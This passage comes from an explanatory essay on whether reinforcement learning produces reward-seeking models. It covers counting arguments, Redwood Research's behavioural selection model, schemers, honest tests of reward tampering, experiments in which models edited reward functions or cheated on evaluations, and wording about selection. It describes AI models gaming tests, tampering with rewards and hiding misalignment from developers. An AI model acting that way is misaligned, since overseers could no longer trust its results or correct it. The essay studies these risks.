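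Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the argument more severely in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), pointing out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, vastly more fail on other examples than generalise well, yet ordinary training mostly finds ones that generalise. The experiments with random labels illustrate the same point.

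This is a decisive objection to counting goals or functions as if they were equally likely. It is less damaging to a version that weights each kind of model by how much of the parameter space it takes up, since that measure predicted which functions SGD would find in several standard networks. But nobody has measured how much of the parameter space schemers take up, so this version doesn't yet support either answer.

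### Motives in a causal graph

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a way to combine selection with other influences, which the organisation calls the behavioural selection model. It starts from the fact that developers train a model and then put it to work, so the motives that matter are the ones that still influence its behaviour in deployment. A causal graph shows how a motive's present actions affect its later influence. In simplified form:

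action → reward → return → influence in deployment → long-term power

An action's return is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Basic policy gradient methods reinforce each action in proportion to its return, and this reinforcement affects whether the motive behind the action persists into deployment. What the model then does with its influence in deployment, such as gaining power, is the last step in this causal chain.

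Three kinds of motives can lead to behaviour that does about as well as possible under this selection. Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers aim at a consequence of that influence. The third kind is a mixture of motives aimed at things earlier in the chain, such as completing tasks, that together produce the same behaviour. Because all three do equally well, selection does not favour any one of them. Which one emerges then depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", meaning how readily training produces each motive for reasons other than its effect on behaviour.

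Suppose a motive to do the task is initially 100 times as likely as a reward-seeking one, but reward-seeking earns slightly more reward, and each round of training multiplies its odds relative to the task motive by 1.01. The two become equally likely after about 463 rounds. If they earned the same reward, the odds would stay at 100 to 1 however long training lasted. The argument from lower loss is about the factor of 1.01, while Turner's original argument was mostly about the initial odds.

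Redwood Research thinks the priors may favour fitness-seekers over schemers. Both have a single goal that applies in every context, so training on many tasks can reinforce it. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the checking may fade from disuse, and the schemer may become a fitness-seeker.

By the same reasoning, reward-seeking is only one of several possible results. A model might care about reward for the whole episode, about the return on its current action (the reward from that action onwards), or about being the model that developers deploy. Suppose three actions earn rewards of 6, 0 and 2, with no discount for delay. Their returns are 8, 2 and 2, so a model that cared only about the return on its third action would ignore the 6 it had already earned. But language models are normally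 given a single reward at the end. If that reward is 2, every action has a return of 2, so caring about the episode and caring about the current action lead to the same behaviour, and training cannot distinguish them.

To look for these differences, developers could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They would truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory, a model that cares only about reward in the current episode would do so even if it knew that developers would then not deploy it, while a model that wanted to be deployed would refuse. Real models may have mixed motives, and a reward-seeker may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer.

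Developers who keep retraining models that fail such tests may end up with models whose goal is to pass them. This resembles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, in which removing fast replicators left organisms that stopped replicating when tested. Redwood Research therefore warns that removing obvious reward-seekers could leave models whose misalignment is harder to detect.

### Evidence from trained models

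Language models now often cheat on their tasks, and people have asked Turner whether this refutes his thesis. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by changing the function that calculates it. His essay was about reward optimisation, and he believes that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

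He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead the model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the training did not produce a habit of tampering, but weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general, since a model can also pursue reward by choosing whichever answer it expects to score best. The experiment dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable.

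Later evidence is harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's evaluation, but it could have done so either because it sought reward or because it had learned to pass tests by any means. The Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* tampered with the program that checked their answers, but mostly when an instruction pointed to the loophole.

Another experiment comes closer to reward-seeking. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents describing supposed biases in the reward models used to train AI, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it was acting on its beliefs about what reward models favour, not just repeating what had earned a reward. The experiment shows that such a motive can exist and generalise, but not that ordinary training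 produces it, because the researchers set out to create a model with this objective.

A model's written reasoning also does not show whether it seeks reward. If it writes that an action will get a higher reward, it may value reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Turner adds that it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating something it has read about how AIs think. Redwood Research sees signs of reward-seeking variants in some current models, though it regards the eventual outcome as far from certain.

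Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He accepts that models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts, and he thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He also worries that models may learn from their training text that smart AIs always pursue reward, and then pursue it too because they see themselves as smart AIs.

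### What each side predicts

Turner still predicts that nobody will train a system with reinforcement learning and see it spontaneously become a reward optimiser. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system that tried to influence the reward signal itself and that, across varied situations, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.

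Someone who accepts the argument from lower loss should expect such results to become more likely as models get better at predicting their graders, especially where graders make many mistakes. Redwood Research's account allows for a third outcome, in which developers train away obvious reward-seeking but are left with a model whose goal is to be deployed. The table compares three idealised models that might all earn high rewards in training.

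| Situation | Model that cares about the task | Reward-seeker | Model that wants to be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must choose between reward without the task and the task without reward | Chooses the task | Chooses the reward | Chooses whatever makes deployment more likely |
| It knows that a grader will reward a wrong answer | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer | Gives whichever answer makes deployment more likely |
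| Developers honestly offer it control of its reward, in isolation | Leaves the reward alone | Sets it to the maximum | Leaves it alone |

The first and last models behave the same way in the honest test, so passing it is evidence against simple reward-seeking but not against a wish to be deployed. A schemer that expected to gain more power by being deployed would probably pass too.

If a reward optimiser does appear, Turner and his critics would still disagree about why. Turner has made a second prediction for this case, which fails only if there is evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stories about AI. One test would be to repeat the experiment on a model trained on text that never mentions AI. If that model didn't seek reward, the result would support Turner's suspicion that language models learn the role of reward seeker from their training text. If it still did, it would be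 much more plausible that models come to seek reward because doing so lowers their loss.

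## Wording that keeps the two claims apart

Some of the disagreement about reward-seeking comes from ambiguous wording. Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, wrote that reinforcement learning would obviously exert selection pressure towards a model whose goal closely matched the reward. One reader replied that this was not obvious, because training would have no path to that model if the models nearby in parameter space earned low rewards. In another comment thread, Ringer explained that by "selection pressure towards a model" he generally meant that the model would score highly. He considered it an open question whether SGD was likely to reach it. He thought the example of the gunsmith's wolves illustrated the difference clearly, and he invited suggestions for better language.

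### Four meanings of "selected for"

The statement "X was selected for" can mean at least four things:

- X would score well if it were present.
- X became more common because it raised the score.
- X became more common because it accompanied something else that raised the score.
- X is what the process tends to end at.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) to distinguish traits that cause success from traits that merely accompany it. As Luque (2016) explains in *From Toys to Games*, the toy has four levels, with narrower holes on the lower ones. Balls of various sizes and colours start at the top. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. They get there because they are small, and their colour makes no difference.

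*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. In the toy, there is selection for smallness but only selection of greenness.

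The toy can illustrate all four meanings if we suppose that a small gold ball would fit through every hole, but nobody has put one in.

| Meaning of "selected for" | In the toy | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Would score well if present | Being small and gold | Rifles in wolves |
| Spread because it raised the score | Being small | Citrate use in Lenski's flask |
| Spread by accompanying something else | Being green | Bad behaviour in unrelated areas after training on insecure code |
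| Is what the process tends to end at | Whatever usually lies at the bottom when the shaking stops | Design 100, when the three-bit process starts at 000 |

Sober's definition of "selection for" compares a trait with alternatives present in the population. No wolf has a rifle, so there is no selection for rifles among wolves. We can say only that a wolf with a rifle would do well.

Selection for a trait does not guarantee that the trait spreads. Suppose a looser version of the toy lets 80% of clean small balls and 40% of clean large ones reach the bottom. Suppose also that glue on a ball cuts its chance to a quarter of what it would be if clean. If nine in ten small balls have glue and no large ones do, 26% of the small balls and 40% of the large ones reach the bottom. Being small helps any given ball, but large balls make up a greater share of the balls at the bottom than at the top.

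The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anything could settle which of two linked traits selection is for. Evolution has no mind to choose between them, and he thought there were no laws about which traits are fitter, since both large and small animals flourish. Sober answered that causes settle the matter. The toy selects for size rather than colour, because its holes would stop a large green ball. He also argued that there can be general rules about selection if they specify the circumstances. For example, suppose some parents produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, while others produce more daughters. If mating is random and both sexes take the same resources to rear, there will be selection for equal numbers. This claim is much easier to check than "evolution favours equal numbers", because it specifies the alternatives and the conditions.

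An observer who sees only small green balls and large balls of other colours cannot tell whether size or colour matters. Adding some large green balls would show which one does. When two traits usually, but not always, occur together, biologists can estimate the effect of each by comparing individuals that differ in only one of them. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold's 1983 paper on measuring selection on correlated traits stimulated many field studies, according to Svensson's *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2023).

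Luque objects that the toy presents selection as a filter and leaves out replication. In his alternative, no ball ever disappears. Each generation, a blue ball makes two copies of itself and a red ball makes one. If the population starts with one of each, it has 243 blue balls and 32 red ones by the sixth generation, so blue has gone from half the total to 88% without any filtering. This is a fair criticism of the toy as a picture of evolution, but it does not undermine the distinction between causes and accompaniments. If all the balls are the same size, their size has nothing to do with the spread of blue.

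Sober's distinction does not settle every question about training, however. In CoinRun, either going to the coin or going to the end of the level could have caused an agent to earn the reward, so neither rule merely accompanied the cause, as greenness did. Predicting what the agent will do when the coin moves requires knowing which rule it learned, and asking which rule training "really" selected for does not help with that.

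Even careful writers switch between meanings of "selected". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) defines being selected as gaining influence over an AI's behaviour. It later mentions forms of cheating that are "in theory selected for" but that many models probably never tried during training. Under the paper's definition, training did not select cheating that a model never tried, because behaviour that never occurs cannot gain influence. The phrase "cheating that would have earned more reward" would avoid the problem.

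### Plainer versions of common phrases

Other common phrases cause similar trouble, and some also attribute motives to a model without evidence.

| Phrase | Ambiguity | Plainer replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Training selects for X" | X would score well, X has become more common, or training will end at X | "A model that did X would earn more reward", "Training made X more common", or "We expect training to produce X because…" |
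| "The model is incentivised to X" | The model expects to benefit from X, or training makes X more likely after it occurs | "The model does X because it expects…" or "When the model does X, training makes X more likely" |
| "The optimiser wants X" | The optimiser may be the training algorithm or the trained model, and neither need have X as a goal | "From the current parameters, moving towards X lowers the loss" |
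| "The model gets reward" | The model receives the reward as an input, or only the training program uses it | "The program scored the attempt and adjusted the model's parameters" |
| "Evolution optimised for X" | X caused success or accompanied it, and was the best possible trait or just better than its rivals | "In this environment, animals with X left more offspring because of X" |
| "Reinforcement learning maximises reward" | Training raises the average reward, training reaches the maximum, or the model tries to get reward | "Training raised the average reward from 40 to 60" |

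The choice of preposition can also help keep the two claims apart. In a footnote to his essay on reward, Turner distinguishes a model optimised by reward from a model optimising for reward. Any model trained by reinforcement learning fits the first description, but it need not fit the second.

According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), people discussing "reward hacking" often fail to distinguish the behaviour from the motives behind it. Two models might both write the expected test answers into a program, one because it seeks reward and the other because of habits that worked in training. If both became more capable, the reward-seeker would have a reason to find new ways of getting reward, while the other would be less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. "The model wrote the test answers into its program" describes the behaviour without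 assuming either motive.

### Chiselling, breeding and predicting

Turner proposed a broader change of vocabulary, replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", and described reward as chiselling patterns of thought into a network. With this wording, the prediction that a robot will seize the button that delivers its reward becomes a prediction that it will seize a button that changes how it thinks. It is then no longer obvious why the robot would want to. The new wording draws attention to the network's present state and to what each update changes, and so to variation and paths.

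One drawback is that claims about thoughts are harder to check than claims about actions. Turner, for example, first wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. This is not true of policy gradient methods in general, so in November 2022 he corrected it and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The chisel metaphor also suggests a sculptor with a finished shape in mind, which gradient descent does not have. And it does not help researchers compare the scores of different policies. Turner still finds that comparison useful for suggesting ways training might go wrong, provided that researchers then check whether each is plausible.

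Ringer preferred to describe reward as selection rather than incentive. He compared reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest, whereas people often compare it to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. In Ringer's version, the descendants eventually sit on command, though no dog ever gets a biscuit. In the basic method he had in mind, the training program uses the reward and the model never receives it. This wording stops readers from assuming that a model must want reward. Ringer also found that it made CoinRun less puzzling, because training could favour "go to the coin" and "go right" equally.

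But breeders can succeed without knowing why some dogs sit, whereas gradient descent uses each parameter's effect on the loss. The comparison can also suggest that training picks from all possible high-scoring models, which repeats the gunsmith's mistake. Some systems also do receive reward as an input, including the decision transformer, which Ringer acknowledged.

He also drew too strong a conclusion from the new wording. He wrote that a model's learned goal obviously could not be to get more reward, because the model does not see the reward. But a model can have a goal about something it never receives as input, such as a reward it has only read about.

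A third proposal, in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, distinguishes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. In predictive optimisation, predictions about how to achieve the outcome guide behaviour, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. In selective optimisation, a process has kept or strengthened behaviour that achieved the outcome, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Many cases combine the two. Dog breeders, for example, use predictions to direct selection.

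This vocabulary is useful for explaining past success. Someone who mistakes selection for prediction may think that the behaviour was intended, or expect it to adapt sensibly to new circumstances. Bacteria that resist one drug, for example, cannot plan for the next. The vocabulary is less useful for forecasting, because we can know that a process is selective without knowing which solutions it can reach. The categories also overlap, since selection can produce systems that predict. In the discussion under the post, one commenter doubted that gradient descent is selective at all, because it has no pool of candidates to accept or reject. Another replied that it could be seen as choosing among all the small steps available from its current position.

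### Rewriting an argument about approval

An approval-maximiser here means a model that chooses whichever answer it expects people to approve of most, both in training and afterwards. The argument "Training rewards approval, so we will get approval-maximisers" depends on four claims.

1. **Score.** A model that always gave the answer people approve of most would earn at least as much reward as any other. This is true by definition if the reward is people's approval. If a reward model supplies the reward instead, it is true only as far as that model predicts approval correctly.

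2. **Variation.** During training, the model sometimes chooses an answer because it expects approval. This is plausible for language models, which have read a great deal about what people approve of. The Anthropic experiment on hidden objectives produced a model of a similar kind, though only by design.

3. **Path.** From the model's present state, relying slightly more on expected approval earns slightly more reward. This is likely where people make predictable mistakes that the model has not already learned to repeat. Where people approve of the honest answer anyway, an honest model gains nothing by thinking about approval.

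4. **Rivals.** Training is more likely to produce an approval-maximiser than another model that earns about as much approval. Other candidates include a model that tries to help but shares people's misconceptions, a model that agrees out of habit, and a model that wants developers to deploy it. The original argument contains no support for this claim.

Written out in full, the argument becomes:

> People's approval determines the reward, so a model that always gave the most approved answer would score at least as well as any other. Language models can predict approval to some extent, and they probably base some of their answers in training on these predictions. Where people make predictable mistakes, relying more on the predictions earns more reward, so training will probably strengthen that reliance. We therefore expect the model to give approved answers more often on prompts like those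 in training. We do not know whether it will put approval first in other situations, because several other kinds of model would earn about as much reward.

Invented probabilities show why the gap matters. Suppose someone gives the score claim a probability of 99%, and then, assuming that each earlier claim is true, gives variation 80%, path 70% and rivals 20%. All four hold with a probability of about 11%. Becoming certain about the score would hardly change this figure, but raising the probability for rivals to 60% would triple it. (An approval-maximiser might also arise in some other way, so 11% is not the total probability of getting one.)

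Ringer similarly separated two claims in an argument about deception. The original argument was that people sometimes reward a model because it has deceived them, that models will exploit this to get more reward, and that models will therefore become deceptive. Ringer distinguished two ways this could happen. People may approve of behaviour they would reject if they knew more, and training then makes that behaviour more common whatever the model's goals are. Alternatively, training may produce a model whose goal closely tracks people's approval, and that model may deceive them deliberately. Someone who doubts that training will produce such a goal can still expect training to reinforce misleading answers.

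### Is the shorthand harmless?

Many specialists think they can use the usual phrases safely. When Turner published a list of misleading terms, one commenter replied that by "expectation" they meant a probability-weighted average, not a feeling of anticipation, and did not want to say so every time. The commenter proposed criticising arguments rather than vocabulary, since spelling out a flawed step will reveal the flaw. Another participant warned that long substitute phrases make discussions very hard to follow, and recommended testing each step of an argument against a concrete example. A third participant thought that the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument about AI takeover would work just as well if "reward" were replaced by a neutral description of whatever led to reinforcement.

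These are good reasons not to ban the phrases, but expertise does not reliably prevent the mistakes. Turner still believed that trained agents try to maximise reward when he wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. Years later, when language models had begun to cheat on their tasks, he drafted a post conceding that some of his 2022 predictions had been wrong. He then remembered that those predictions were about reward optimisation, not specification gaming. Because the term "reward hacking" covers both, he had nearly retracted a claim that the evidence did not contradict.

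Cotra had written about AIs "playing the training game", which means doing whatever earns reward because they understand how they are being trained. Ringer had been certain this would happen. When he reread her work with reward understood as selection, he concluded that it could happen, but only after training had somehow made the model goal-directed. He had no new evidence about AI systems. He had been certain because he assumed that models want reward, and the old wording had allowed him to assume this without noticing.

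This is one person's account, and Ringer thought most alignment researchers were using the phrases as shorthand rather than sharing his confusion. It still justifies fuller wording when someone infers what training will produce from what scores well. "Training selects for honesty" may be clear enough between colleagues, but if one of them adds "so the model will be honest", the other should ask which dishonest models would have scored just as well.
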